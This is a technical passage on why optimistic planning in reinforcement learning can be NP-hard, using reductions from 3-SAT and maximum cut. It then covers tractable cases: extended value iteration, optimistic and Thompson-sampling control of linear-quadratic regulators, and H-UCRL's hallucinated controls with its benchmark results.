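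No planner can avoid this difficulty in every model unless P = NP. The usual proof starts from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. Deciding whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true is NP-hard. Håstad proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee satisfying more than 7/8 of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together.

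Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, turn such a formula into an environment. At step $h$ the agent sets variable $x_h$ to true or false, and the state is the list of values chosen so far. The only reward, given at the end, is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Their example has three variables, two clauses and a tree of 15 states. One clause is false only when $x_2$ is true and the other two variables are false, and the other clause is false only when $x_2$ is false and the other two are true. Those two assignments earn a reward of one half, and the other six earn 1. With 100 variables the tree has about $2.5\times10^{30}$ states, although the formula may fit on a page or two. The best policy in the tree is an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, so a fast planner for all such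 trees would contradict Håstad's theorem.

The same tree can be written as a KNR. The state is a vector of $n$ numbers that records the assignment so far. The feature function $\phi$ rounds away the noise and returns the next vector in the tree, and $W^*$ is the identity matrix. The KNR allows discontinuous features, so this construction is valid, and if the noise is small, its best policy still solves the formula. The agent knows $W^*$, so it has nothing to learn. A planning oracle for the KNR therefore has to solve a problem that is NP-hard in the worst case.

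### Searching over models when planning is free

In a linear bandit, a task with a single step, the agent chooses a vector $x$ from a set $\mathcal X$ and receives an average reward of $\theta^\top x$, where the vector $\theta$ is unknown. If $\mathcal X$ is a polytope (a region with flat sides, such as a cube), finding the best action for a known $\theta$ is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even in many dimensions.

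An optimistic agent has an ellipsoid of candidates for $\theta$, just as LC3 has one for $W$. The ellipsoid contains every $\theta$ with $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Lambda(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\beta$, where $\hat\theta$ is the ridge estimate and $\Lambda$ records the directions that past actions have covered. Each candidate has the form $\theta=\hat\theta+\Lambda^{-1/2}v$ for some vector $v$ no longer than $\sqrt\beta$. Its reward for $x$ is $\hat\theta^\top x+v^\top\Lambda^{-1/2}x$, which is largest when $v$ points in the direction of $\Lambda^{-1/2}x$. Hence

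$$\max_{\theta}\;\theta^\top x=\hat\theta^\top x+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}.$$

For any one action, the reward under the most favourable model thus has a simple formula, the estimated reward plus a multiple of the action's epistemic uncertainty. The agent must then maximise this sum over $\mathcal X$, and the second term is a norm. Maximising a norm over a polytope is hard, unlike minimising one, because the largest value lies at a corner, and a corner can have a higher value than all its neighbours without being the best overall. Checking every corner is impractical in high dimensions, since a cube in 50 dimensions has about $10^{15}$ of them.

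A short reduction proves that the problem is NP-hard. In the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, one divides the $n$ nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Let $\mathcal X$ be the cube of vectors with entries between −1 and 1, and let the sign of $x_i$ give the group of node $i$. At a corner of the cube, the number of links between the groups is

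$$\tfrac14\sum_{(i,j)}(x_i-x_j)^2=\tfrac14\,x^\top Lx,$$

where the sum runs over all links and $L$ is the matrix that makes the equation true. Now take an agent whose past rewards were all zero, so that $\hat\theta=0$, and whose past actions make $\Lambda^{-1}$ proportional to $L+I$. (Such a history exists, because up to scale any positive definite matrix can arise as $\Lambda$.) The identity matrix adds the same amount, $n$, at every corner. The agent's optimistic action is therefore a maximum cut.

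The problem is hard because the data give $\Lambda$ off-diagonal entries, which link the coordinates. If $\Lambda$ were diagonal, the norm would be the same at every corner of the cube, and the agent could choose each sign from $\hat\theta$ alone.

Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) analysed two optimistic algorithms for this task in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*. The first has close to the best possible regret, but they warn that it may be intractable to compute on a polytope. The second runs efficiently on a polytope, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt n$. It replaces the ellipsoid with a larger set that has only $2n$ corners, so the agent can solve one linear program per corner and keep the best answer.

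The same norm appears in tasks with many steps. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns its reward function from a person's comparisons of whole trajectories. The value of a policy is $\theta^\top\phi(\pi)$, where $\phi(\pi)$ is the average total of the features along its trajectories. In a finite environment the achievable vectors $\phi(\pi)$ fill a polytope, so choosing a policy is again a linear bandit problem. They point out that several earlier methods maximise a norm over these vectors, which is intractable even in small finite problems. Their own method draws $\theta$ at random instead, which leaves an ordinary planning problem.

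### Uncertain transitions in a row

With one uncertain step, the agent can at least find the best model for a given policy easily. With several, even that becomes difficult. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles*, show where the trouble starts. Their agent has $K$ simulators with dynamics $P_1,\dots,P_K$, and the true dynamics are a weighted mixture of them. The weights at each state and action are $W\phi(s,a)$, with known features $\phi$ and an unknown matrix $W$. If the rewards are known, the value of a policy that picks action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies

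$$V_h(s)=r(s,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}[W\phi(s,a)]_k\sum_{s'}P_k(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

In optimistic planning, both $W$ and the values $V_{h+1}$ are unknown, and the Bellman equation multiplies them. This makes the equation bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each unknown when the other is fixed. The midpoint of two solutions to a bilinear equation can fail to be a solution, so the problem lacks the convexity that makes linear programs easy to solve. Maximisation under bilinear constraints is NP-hard in general. Modi and colleagues know of no efficient method for their problem, even with finitely many states and actions and a confidence set with flat sides. They assume an oracle for optimistic planning in addition to one for ordinary planning.

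A small example shows what goes wrong. A fair coin sends the agent into one of two corridors, and each corridor has two gates in a row. The gates in the left corridor each open with probability $w$, and those in the right corridor with probability $1-w$. The agent earns 1 if it gets through both gates. It has no choices to make, so there is only one policy, with value

$$\tfrac12\bigl[w^2+(1-w)^2\bigr].$$

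If the data allow any $w$ between 0.1 and 0.8, the most favourable model is $w=0.1$, with a value of 0.41. But a search that starts at $w=0.6$ and moves in the direction that increases the value stops at $w=0.8$, where the value is 0.34. Between these two points the value falls to 0.25. With one unknown number the agent can check both ends of the interval, but with $d$ unknown numbers there may be $2^d$ combinations of ends to check.

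Dynamic programming does not help, because it chooses $w$ separately at each state. It would use $w=0.8$ in the left corridor and $w=0.1$ in the right one, giving a value of 0.725, which no single model in the set can produce. UCRL2 avoids this problem because it has a separate confidence region for each state-action pair, so the most favourable choice at one pair never conflicts with the choice at another.

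In the KNR the unknown matrix enters in a more complicated way, because the predicted state goes back into $\phi$ at the next step. Even with the simplest dynamics, $s_{h+1}=w\,s_h$ plus noise, the average state after 20 steps is $w^{20}$ times the initial state, a factor of 0.12 for $w=0.9$ and 6.7 for $w=1.1$.

### A satisfiability problem inside OLIVE

Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, prove that the search can be NP-hard in an environment with very few states. Their subject is OLIVE, an optimistic algorithm that Jiang and colleagues published in 2017 for tasks with rich observations such as images. OLIVE has no dynamics model. It searches over pairs of a value function $g$, which predicts the future reward from each state, and a policy $\pi$. Among the pairs that agree with its data, it picks the one with the highest predicted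 value at the start. A pair agrees with the data if its prediction errors,

$$g(s)-r-g(s'),$$

average to zero over each batch of past transitions, counting only those where the action taken is the one $\pi$ would choose. Here $r$ is the reward received and $s'$ the next state.

Dann and colleagues turn a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into an environment for OLIVE. Each variable $x_i$ has two end states, one for "true" and one for "false". One of them pays 1 and the other pays 0, and OLIVE does not know which. There are therefore $2^n$ possible environments, one for each assignment. Each clause also has a state, and the agent begins in a separate start state with three types of action:

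- "Try $x_i$" leads to one of the two end states of $x_i$, each with probability one half.
- "Try $C_j$" leads to the state of clause $j$ and costs $1/m$.
- "Solve" leads to the state of a clause picked uniformly at random.

In a clause state the agent has seven actions, one for each combination of truth values that makes the clause true. Each action leads to one of the three end states that match its combination, each with probability 1/3. Take the clause $(\bar x_2\vee x_3\vee\bar x_5)$, where $\vee$ means "or" and a bar means "not". The action that sets the first literal to false and the other two to true leads to "$x_2$ true", "$x_3$ true" or "$x_5$ false".

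After OLIVE has tried every variable and every clause, its data impose two main conditions on $g$. The values of the two end states of each variable add up to 1, because one of them gives a reward and the agent reaches both equally often. The value of a clause state is the average value of the three end states that the chosen action can lead to. Both conditions hold in all $2^n$ environments, so the data do not favour any assignment.

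If some assignment satisfies the formula, OLIVE can predict a value of 1 at the start by giving value 1 to the end states that match the assignment and 0 to the others. Each clause then has an action whose three end states all have value 1, so "solve" also has value 1.

Conversely, suppose the highest predicted value is 1. "Try $x_i$" is worth only one half and "try $C_j$" at most $1-1/m$, so the policy must choose "solve", and every clause state must be worth 1. Then the three end states the policy can reach from each clause state are worth 1, and their opposites are worth 0. These predictions don't contradict each other, so they define an assignment. Every clause has a true literal under this assignment, because no action corresponds to three false literals. The highest predicted value is therefore 1 exactly when the formula has a solution, so an algorithm that could always perform OLIVE's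 optimistic step quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

OLIVE can reach this situation in an actual run, after $m+n+1$ rounds. However, its specification leaves open which of several equally good pairs to choose and which time step to learn from, and the proof by Dann and colleagues needs these choices to be made in the least favourable way.

Planning in any one of these environments is easy, since there are only $2n+m+1$ states. A planning oracle would not help, because dynamic programming already solves the planning problem in polynomial time. Dann and colleagues make the same argument about oracles for classification, regression and linear programming. All three can be implemented in polynomial time when there are few states, so OLIVE cannot carry out its search with polynomially many calls to them unless P = NP.

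The learning task, by contrast, is easy. A simple agent that recorded the reward in each end state would soon learn which ones give reward, and could then find the best policy by dynamic programming. OLIVE does not exploit this because it averages its errors over whole batches. It has to average them because it is meant for tasks in which the agent may never see the same image twice.

### Tasks that are hard for every algorithm

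Other results apply to every algorithm. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks with deterministic transitions, a constant number of actions and linear optimal value functions, meaning that each value is a weighted sum of known features. An agent can find a near-optimal policy in these tasks from a polynomial number of queries to the environment. But the paper proves that no randomised algorithm can do so in polynomial time unless NP = RP, where RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a small chance of error. In ordinary regression, by contrast, linearity makes a problem easy both to learn from few data and to compute.

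*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens this to a lower bound on running time that grows exponentially with the number of features and the horizon. The proof needs a stronger conjecture, the randomised exponential time hypothesis, under which there is a constant $c>0$ such that no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT with $v$ variables in $2^{cv}$ steps with an error probability of at most one third.

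Karimi and Tan use their tree of assignments to test whether the task becomes easier when the values of many policies are linear in the features, not just those of the best one. They call a problem partially $q^\pi$-realisable if the values of all policies in a given set are linear in the features, and the goal is to find a policy nearly as good as the best in that set. The first set they consider contains greedy policies. In the tree, each of these policies sets every variable to a fixed value regardless of earlier choices, so it corresponds to one assignment.

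The values are linear because setting some of a clause's variables leaves a shorter clause over the remaining ones. One feature can record the share of clauses that are already true, and another feature for each possible leftover clause can record how often it occurs. The weight of a leftover clause is 1 if the policy will make it true and 0 otherwise. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 million possible leftover clauses, compared with $2.5\times10^{30}$ states.

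In this tree, the task is NP-hard even when an error of 0.05 is allowed. If the formula has a solution, the best greedy policy earns 1, so a policy within 0.05 of it satisfies at least 95 per cent of the clauses. Håstad's theorem shows that, for formulas that have a solution, it is NP-hard to satisfy any fixed fraction of the clauses above 7/8. The task remains NP-hard if the agent can query a simulator at any state and action.

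Karimi and Tan also consider softmax policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that depend smoothly on a score. For these policies, the running time must grow almost exponentially in $d^{1/3}$, where $d$ is the number of features, if the randomised exponential time hypothesis holds. Efficient algorithms do exist for an agent with such a simulator if the values of all policies are linear. In the hard examples, the features that define the policy set differ from those that make the values linear. Karimi and Tan leave open the case where the same features do both.

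The tree is hard because of the planning it requires. Anyone who has the formula can work out the simulator's answer to every query, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of data. A planning oracle that accepted the formula as its model would solve the problem in one call, so the result does not show that learning is hard for an agent with a planning oracle.

### Worst cases, small errors and hard steps

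All these proofs use environments built to encode a puzzle. A robot's dynamics may not encode one, and the results do not show how often hard cases occur in practice.

Most of them also leave room for approximation. If the agent's plan is always within $\varepsilon$ of the optimistic maximum, its regret bound grows by at most $\varepsilon K$ over $K$ episodes. An error of $1/\sqrt K$ adds at most $\sqrt K$, which does not change the order of the bound. The maximum cut argument rules out fast exact solutions, but Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 that a fast algorithm can always find a cut with at least 87.8 per cent of the largest possible number of links.

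For OLIVE, the errors that matter are small. If the best assignment violates only one of a formula's $m$ clauses, "solve" can still be worth $1-1/(3m)$. With 200 clauses, a planner has to detect a difference of 1/600 to distinguish this formula from one with a solution. If the allowed error is $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, the planner needs that precision only once $K$ reaches about 360,000. Dann and colleagues prove that errors shrinking polynomially with the size of the problem remain NP-hard to reach, so approximation delays the difficulty but does not remove it. Karimi and Tan's result is more robust to approximation, since it already holds for an error of 0.05.

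Even if one algorithm contains a hard step, other algorithms may solve the same task efficiently. In the linear bandit, the optimistic step is NP-hard on a polytope, yet Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin give an efficient algorithm for bandits with linear costs whose regret grows at the optimal rate of $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. Posterior sampling also avoids the norm term in the optimistic objective. The lecture notes *bandit theory part ii* (2016) point out that an agent that can sample efficiently from its posterior over $\theta$ needs only one linear optimisation per round.

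## Problems where optimistic planning can be computed

Some problems allow fast optimistic planning because the agent can treat the choice of model as part of its action. At each step it picks a real action and, within the limits set by the data, where that action leads. The task then has one known model and a larger set of actions, so an ordinary planner can search it. In finite tasks this has almost no downside. In continuous tasks it lets the agent consider more models than the data allow, and the regret proof has to account for the extra models.

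### Extended value iteration

Jaksch and colleagues compute UCRL2's optimistic policy with a procedure called extended value iteration. Let $\mathcal C_k(s,a)$ be UCRL2's confidence region of next-state distributions for one state-action pair. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats each choice within a region as a fictitious action. In an episodic task the planner works backwards from the last step and computes

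$$\tilde V_h(s)=\max_a\Bigl\{r(s,a)+\max_{p\in\mathcal C_k(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\tilde V_{h+1}(s')\Bigr\}.$$

When each state-action pair has its own confidence region, optimistic planning is dynamic programming with an extra maximum over the models in that region. The planner can solve this maximum separately for each pair, because the regions are separate and a higher value at the next step never lowers the value of an earlier state.

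UCRL2's regions contain the transition distributions whose summed absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most $b$. The planner can then find the inner maximum without a search, by adding $b/2$ to the probability of the most valuable next state and taking the same amount from the least valuable ones, starting with the worst.

Suppose an agent has two actions with no immediate reward and three possible next states, with planned values of 8, 5 and 1. The agent has tried action 2 sixteen times as often as action 1. The confidence radius shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits, so it is four times smaller for action 2.

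| Action | Observed frequencies | Radius $b$ | Value in the fitted model | Most favourable probabilities | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.45, 0.5, 0.05 | 6.15 |

A greedy planner picks action 2, but extended value iteration picks action 1. In the two-route example, the same step moves 0.39 of probability from "blocked" to "through", which gives the risky route its optimistic value of 0.79.

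The planner sorts the next states by value only once per step, then needs about $S$ operations for each state-action pair. This takes roughly $S^2A$ operations per step, the same order as ordinary dynamic programming. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is about ten million operations.

The planner may choose different distributions for the same state-action pair at different steps of the episode, even if the real dynamics never change. The planned value can then be slightly higher than any single allowed model would give. The regret proof still holds, because the simulation lemma adds up one-step errors, and every chosen distribution lies within the same radius of the observed frequencies.

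A more serious weakness is that the inner maximum can move probability to a valuable state that the agent has never reached from the current one. Tossou and colleagues note that after $N$ visits, UCRL2's regions allow it to add probability of order $\sqrt{S/N}$ to such a state, whereas the regions of their own algorithm, UCRL-V, allow only about $1/N$. With four states and 400 visits, and ignoring constants, the limits are 0.1 and 0.0025. UCRL3, from *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, changes the planning step as well, by restricting the inner maximum to a set of next states chosen from the data.

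### Linear-quadratic control

Extended value iteration needs a table of states. In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory, states and actions are vectors of real numbers, but the structure is simple enough to make up for it. The dynamics and the cost per step are

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+\epsilon_t,\qquad c_t=s_t^\top Qs_t+a_t^\top Ra_t.$$

The agent knows the cost matrices $Q$ and $R$ but has to learn $A$ and $B$. The task is usually one long run of $T$ steps. Regret is the total cost minus $T$ times the long-run average cost of the best controller. That controller's action is a fixed matrix times the state, $a=Ks$, and if the agent knew $A$ and $B$, it could find $K$ by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation.

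The dynamics are a KNR whose features are the state and action themselves, so the ellipsoid from LC3 applies. In 2011 Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proved that optimistic planning over such an ellipsoid has regret of order $\sqrt T$, but their algorithm has to solve a non-convex problem, and they gave no efficient way to solve it.

Abeille and Lazaric (2020), in *Efficient Optimistic Exploration in Linear-Quadratic Regulators via Lagrangian Relaxation*, supplied one, and took the idea from extended value iteration. If $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are the estimates, the next state under any model in the ellipsoid is

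$$As+Ba+\epsilon=\hat As+\hat Ba+v+\epsilon,\qquad \|v\|\le\sqrt{\beta}\,u(s,a),$$

where $v$ is the difference that the choice of model makes. Abeille and Lazaric drop the model and let the agent choose $v$ directly, as a second control. With $d_s$ state coordinates and $d_a$ action coordinates, the number of controls rises from $d_a$ to $d_a+d_s$.

Suppose a system has one state coordinate, estimates $\hat A=1.1$ and $\hat B=0.5$, $\beta=1$, and a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with entries 100 for the state and 25 for the action. In state 2 with action −1, the estimates predict a next state of 1.7, and the uncertainty is $\sqrt{4/100+1/25}\approx0.28$. Since the cost is lowest near zero, the agent sets $v=-0.28$ and plans for a next state of 1.42. Choosing $v$ adds no cost, and $v$ can be larger where the data are thin, so the plan favours controllers that pass through poorly explored states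 and actions.

The limit on $v$ has to hold at every step, and standard LQR theory does not cover such limits. Abeille and Lazaric therefore require only that $\|v\|^2-\beta u(s,a)^2$ have a long-run average of at most zero. The true system meets the limit at every step, so it also meets it on average. This means the relaxed plan is still optimistic, with a cost no higher than the true optimum.

They then turn the average limit into a price $\mu$ and minimise the long-run average of

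$$s^\top Qs+a^\top Ra+\mu\bigl(\|v\|^2-\beta\,u(s,a)^2\bigr).$$

Every term is quadratic, including $u(s,a)^2$, so for a fixed Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ the problem is an ordinary LQR with more controls, and one Riccati equation solves it. Let $D(\mu)$ be the minimum for a given $\mu$. Its slope equals the average amount by which the best plan exceeds the limit on $v$, so $\mu$ is too low if the slope is positive and too high if it is negative. The agent can therefore find the right $\mu$ by bisection, solving on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ Riccati equations to reach an error of $\epsilon$.

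This works only if the best Lagrange multiplier gives exactly the minimum of the relaxed problem, a property called strong duality. Strong duality can fail in non-convex problems, and this one is non-convex because the term with $u(s,a)^2$ has a negative sign, but Abeille and Lazaric prove that strong duality holds here. The relaxed LQR has only one quadratic constraint and no limits on the action, whereas the cube in the maximum cut problem limits each coordinate of the action separately. For ordinary quadratic problems with a single quadratic constraint, convex or not, a classical result called the S-lemma gives the same kind of exactness under a mild condition.

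The slope of $D$ can change very fast near the optimal Lagrange multiplier, so a multiplier that is almost right can still let $v$ exceed its limit by a large amount, and the regret proof then fails. The algorithm checks for this and, if it happens, switches to a backup procedure that slightly changes the controller or the cost matrix.

A bad controller can also make the state grow without limit. The agent therefore starts with an identification phase, running randomly chosen linear controllers until its estimates are accurate enough for every later controller to keep the system stable. After that it replans only when the determinant of $\Lambda$ has doubled, which happens about $\log T$ times. Its regret is of order $(d_s+d_a)\sqrt{d_sT}$, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the system's control cost.

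### Greedy control with added noise

In the LQR, the agent does not need optimism to get regret of order $\sqrt T$. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied an agent that computes the best controller as if its estimates were exact and adds random noise to the actions. They proved that the extra cost of this controller grows with the square of the estimation error.

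The $\sqrt T$ rate follows from a short calculation. Noise of variance $\nu$ in the actions adds a cost proportional to $\nu$ per step, because costs are quadratic. After $t$ steps with such noise, the squared estimation error is about $1/(t\nu)$. Ignoring constants, the loss per step is therefore

$$\nu+\frac{1}{t\nu},$$

which is smallest at $\nu=1/\sqrt t$, where it equals $2/\sqrt t$. Summed over $T$ steps, this gives about $4\sqrt T$. If the extra cost grew in proportion to the error itself, the second term would be $1/\sqrt{t\nu}$, the best variance would be of order $t^{-1/3}$, and regret would grow as $T^{2/3}$. Dean and colleagues had proved that slower rate in 2018 for an algorithm based on robust control.

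In the two-route example, a wrong estimate kept the greedy agent from collecting the data that would correct it. In the LQR, a slightly wrong estimate leads to a slightly wrong controller, which still produces data about the whole system once the agent adds some noise. The noise also does little harm, because a small disturbance to the action causes a loss proportional to its square, whereas each random choice of the safe route loses a fixed 0.2.

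Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the lowest possible worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{d_a^2d_sT}$ up to logarithms, and that greedy control with noise reaches it if the agent re-estimates the system at intervals that double in length. Mania and colleagues proved a bound of order $\sqrt{(d_s+d_a)^3T}$. With $d_s=17$ state coordinates and $d_a=6$ action coordinates, the dimension factor is about 25 in the first bound and 110 in the second.

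Their lower bound rests on a family of systems that look identical under the best controller. Let $K_0$ be the best controller for $(A_0,B_0)$, and for any small matrix $\Delta$ consider the system $(A_0-\Delta K_0,\;B_0+\Delta)$. If the agent plays $a=K_0s$, the average next state is

$$(A_0-\Delta K_0)s+(B_0+\Delta)K_0s=(A_0+B_0K_0)s,$$

which does not depend on $\Delta$. The best controller does depend on $\Delta$, so the agent has to depart from $K_0$ to learn which system it faces, and each departure costs something. This rules out the logarithmic regret that some researchers had expected for the LQR.

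The guarantee for greedy control has large constants. Simchowitz and Foster bound the extra cost of a greedy controller by $142\,\|P\|^8$ times the squared estimation error, where $P$ is the matrix that gives the best achievable future cost from each state. If $\|P\|=3$, that factor is about 930,000. The bound applies only once the estimates are close to the truth, so while the agent collects its first data, it needs a controller that keeps the system stable.

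Abeille and Lazaric argue that optimism uses data better, since noise explores all directions equally, including those that hardly affect the cost. Their regret bound grows more slowly than Simchowitz and Foster's with the cost of controlling the system. If all the measures of that cost double, Abeille and Lazaric's bound rises by a factor of about 11, and Simchowitz and Foster's by about 45. But the optimistic bound has an extra factor of $(d_s+d_a)/d_a$, which is large when the state has many more coordinates than the action. Abeille and Lazaric do not know whether optimism really adds this factor or whether it comes from their proof. In their one numerical simulation, the optimistic agent had lower regret than greedy control, even after they tuned the greedy agent's noise.

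### Thompson sampling in the same problem

Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, draws one pair $(A,B)$ from a distribution around the estimates and uses the best controller for that pair. Each draw needs only one Riccati equation. In 2017 Ouyang and colleagues proved that the Bayesian regret of this method is of order $\sqrt T$.

The worst-case analysis of Thompson sampling took longer. In *Thompson Sampling for Linear-Quadratic Control Problems*, Abeille and Lazaric (2017) could prove only a $T^{2/3}$ regret bound. The agent has to draw new models often, because only some draws are optimistic, but every change of controller disturbs the state and adds cost. In 2018 they improved the rate to $\sqrt T$ for systems with a one-dimensional state and conjectured that the same rate holds in general.

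*Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Kargin, Lale and colleagues, 2022) proved the conjecture. Its main new step is to prove that a random draw is optimistic with at least a constant probability, a property called partial optimism. The agent keeps each controller for a fixed number of steps, which limits the disturbance from switching. It also adds noise to its actions early on, so it does not need a stabilising controller at the start.

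The drawback is a factor of $(d_s+d_a)^{d_s+d_a}$ in the regret bound, which is 3,125 for a system with three state and two action coordinates, and ten billion for one with ten coordinates in all. The factor becomes polynomial if the matrix $A+BK$ of the best controller is invertible. Kargin and colleagues also simulated flight control of a Boeing 747 with linearised dynamics, and their agent found a stabilising controller and had competitive regret.

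### Hallucinated controls

A robot with nonlinear dynamics has no Riccati equation. Curi and colleagues nevertheless use the same substitution in their algorithm H-UCRL, short for Hallucinated Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning, and they describe the method of Abeille and Lazaric as its equivalent for the LQR. H-UCRL starts from a calibrated model with mean prediction $\mu_k$ and uncertainty $u_k$, where $u_k$ now has one entry for each state coordinate. It plans with the dynamics

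$$\tilde f(s,a,\eta)=\mu_k(s,a)+\beta_k\,u_k(s,a)\odot\eta,\qquad \eta\in[-1,1]^{d_s},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The vector $\eta$ is the hallucinated control. At $\eta=0$ the next state is the model's mean prediction, and at $\eta=1$ or $\eta=-1$ every coordinate is at one end of its confidence interval. Because the model is calibrated, some $\eta$ reproduces the true dynamics at every state and action. The extended problem therefore includes the real environment, and its best plan is optimistic.

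The planner treats $\tilde f$ as a single known model with actions $(a,\eta)$, but the agent carries out only $a$ in the real environment. Including $\eta$ increases the number of action coordinates from $d_a$ to $d_a+d_s$. For Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state coordinates and 6 action coordinates, the increase is from 6 to 23. This is manageable, but a system with hundreds of state coordinates would give the planner hundreds of extra controls, which reward bonuses don't require.

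In the two-route example, suppose the model predicts the risky route's success probability with a mean of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.155, and $\beta_k=2$. The planner sets $\eta=1$, which gives the risky route a value of $0.4 + 2 \times 0.155 = 0.71$, and takes that route.

In a KNR, H-UCRL lets the planner use dynamics that no model in the ellipsoid has. One matrix $W$ determines the predictions at all states, so raising the prediction at one state changes the predictions at others. The hallucinated control can take a different value at every state, so in the two-corridor example the planner would pick the best odds for each corridor separately. The plan is still optimistic, but the agent may explore to test combinations that no model in the ellipsoid permits.

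H-UCRL removes the search over models, but the remaining planning problem can be hard even in one known model. Curi and colleagues approximate the planning oracle in two stages. Between episodes, a policy-search algorithm trains one neural network to choose $a$ and another to choose $\eta$, and learns an estimate of future reward. During the episode, a short-range planner starts from these networks' outputs, tries random variations of both controls inside the model, and keeps the best. Moldovan and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in 2015 for systems without noise, but it was slow to run.

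### A regret bound that grows exponentially with the horizon

Curi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of H-UCRL over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$L_u^H\,\beta_K^H\,\sqrt{K\,H^3\,I_K},$$

where $I_K$ is the largest possible sum of squared uncertainties over $K$ episodes of data, and $L_u$ bounds how fast the uncertainty changes with the state. The term $I_K$ does the work that the information gain does in LC3's bound.

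The powers of $H$ come from a comparison between the planned and the real trajectory of the same policy. Suppose that both have the same noise, and let $\Delta_n$ be the distance between them after $n$ steps. Then

$$\Delta_{n+1}\le2\beta_k\|u_k(s_n,a_n)\|+(L_f+2\beta_kL_u)\,\Delta_n,$$

where $L_f$ bounds how fast the real dynamics change with the state, and both constants take into account that the action changes with the state too. The first term is the largest new error that $\eta$ can introduce at a real state. The factor in front of $\Delta_n$ includes $2\beta_kL_u$ because the planned state may be more uncertain than the real one, which gives the hallucinated control more room to push the two further apart. If the factor is 2, an early error in an episode of 20 steps can grow more than 500,000 times. Half-Cheetah's episodes last 1,000 steps, and even with a factor of 1.1 the growth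 would be about $10^{41}$.

For Gaussian process models with a squared-exponential kernel, which suits very smooth functions, $\beta_K$ and $I_K$ grow only like powers of $\log K$, so the average loss per episode still goes to zero. For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, $\beta_K$ grows like a power of $K$, and $\beta_K^H$ can make the bound useless when episodes are long.

Chowdhury and Gopalan proved a better bound in 2019 for a similar optimistic method, under a stronger assumption. Their agent knows a limit on how fast the value changes with the state, and it plans only with models that respect this limit. Curi and colleagues show that the factor $\beta_K^H$ would disappear from their bound too if H-UCRL could plan only with models as smooth as the real dynamics. But the agent rarely knows that smoothness, and nobody has a practical way to search over only the smooth models.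 H-UCRL assumes that the dynamics and the model are continuous, but the agent doesn't need to know the constants. The exponential factor enters the proof because this assumption is weaker.

With Gaussian noise of known variance, a different proof should give a bound that is polynomial in the horizon. The hallucinated model lies within $2\beta_ku_k$ of the true dynamics at every state and action, which is all that the Gaussian form of the simulation lemma requires, and the rest of LC3's argument then applies. Curi and colleagues assume much less about the noise. It may be arbitrarily small, in which case the Gaussian lemma gives no useful bound.

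### Where H-UCRL helped

Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with greedy planning and with approximate Thompson sampling on simulated tasks, using five random seeds. All three agents learned an ensemble of five neural networks. They were rewarded for being in a good state and penalised for large actions, and Curi and colleagues varied the size of the penalty.

In the first task, the agent must swing up a hanging pendulum and hold it upright. It gets a reward only near the upright position, so when actions are penalised, small movements just lower its total reward. Without an action penalty, all three agents solved the task, because random variation was enough to find the swing. With a penalty of 0.1, the greedy agent succeeded in only some runs. With a penalty of 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded, and the other agents left the pendulum hanging.

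Averaged over the plausible models, the reward for the swing does not outweigh the effort, so the greedy agent does not try it. H-UCRL tries it because the swing succeeds under the most favourable model. H-UCRL's advantage also held when Curi and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a Gaussian process or an ensemble of networks that do not model the noise.

Two further tasks use a simulated robot arm with seven joints. In Reacher the arm has to move its end to a target, and in Pusher it has to push an object to a target. In both tasks, H-UCRL and the other two agents did equally well after 50 episodes, at every penalty. The reward falls with the square of the distance to the goal, so the agent can tell how to improve even from a poor plan. Curi and colleagues connect this with the result of Mania and colleagues that greedy control is enough in the LQR.

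To test that explanation, they changed Reacher's reward so that the arm was rewarded only when its end was close to the target. In this Sparse-Reacher version, H-UCRL did better than the other two agents, especially with larger penalties. The robot and its dynamics were unchanged, so the difference came from the reward.

Half-Cheetah, which rewards running speed, is the hardest of the tasks. H-UCRL learned faster than both alternatives over 250 episodes at every penalty, including zero, and its lead was largest at the highest penalty. Curi and colleagues attribute this result to the complicated way the joints have to work together. Sparse rewards cannot explain it, because a reward for speed guides the agent from the start.

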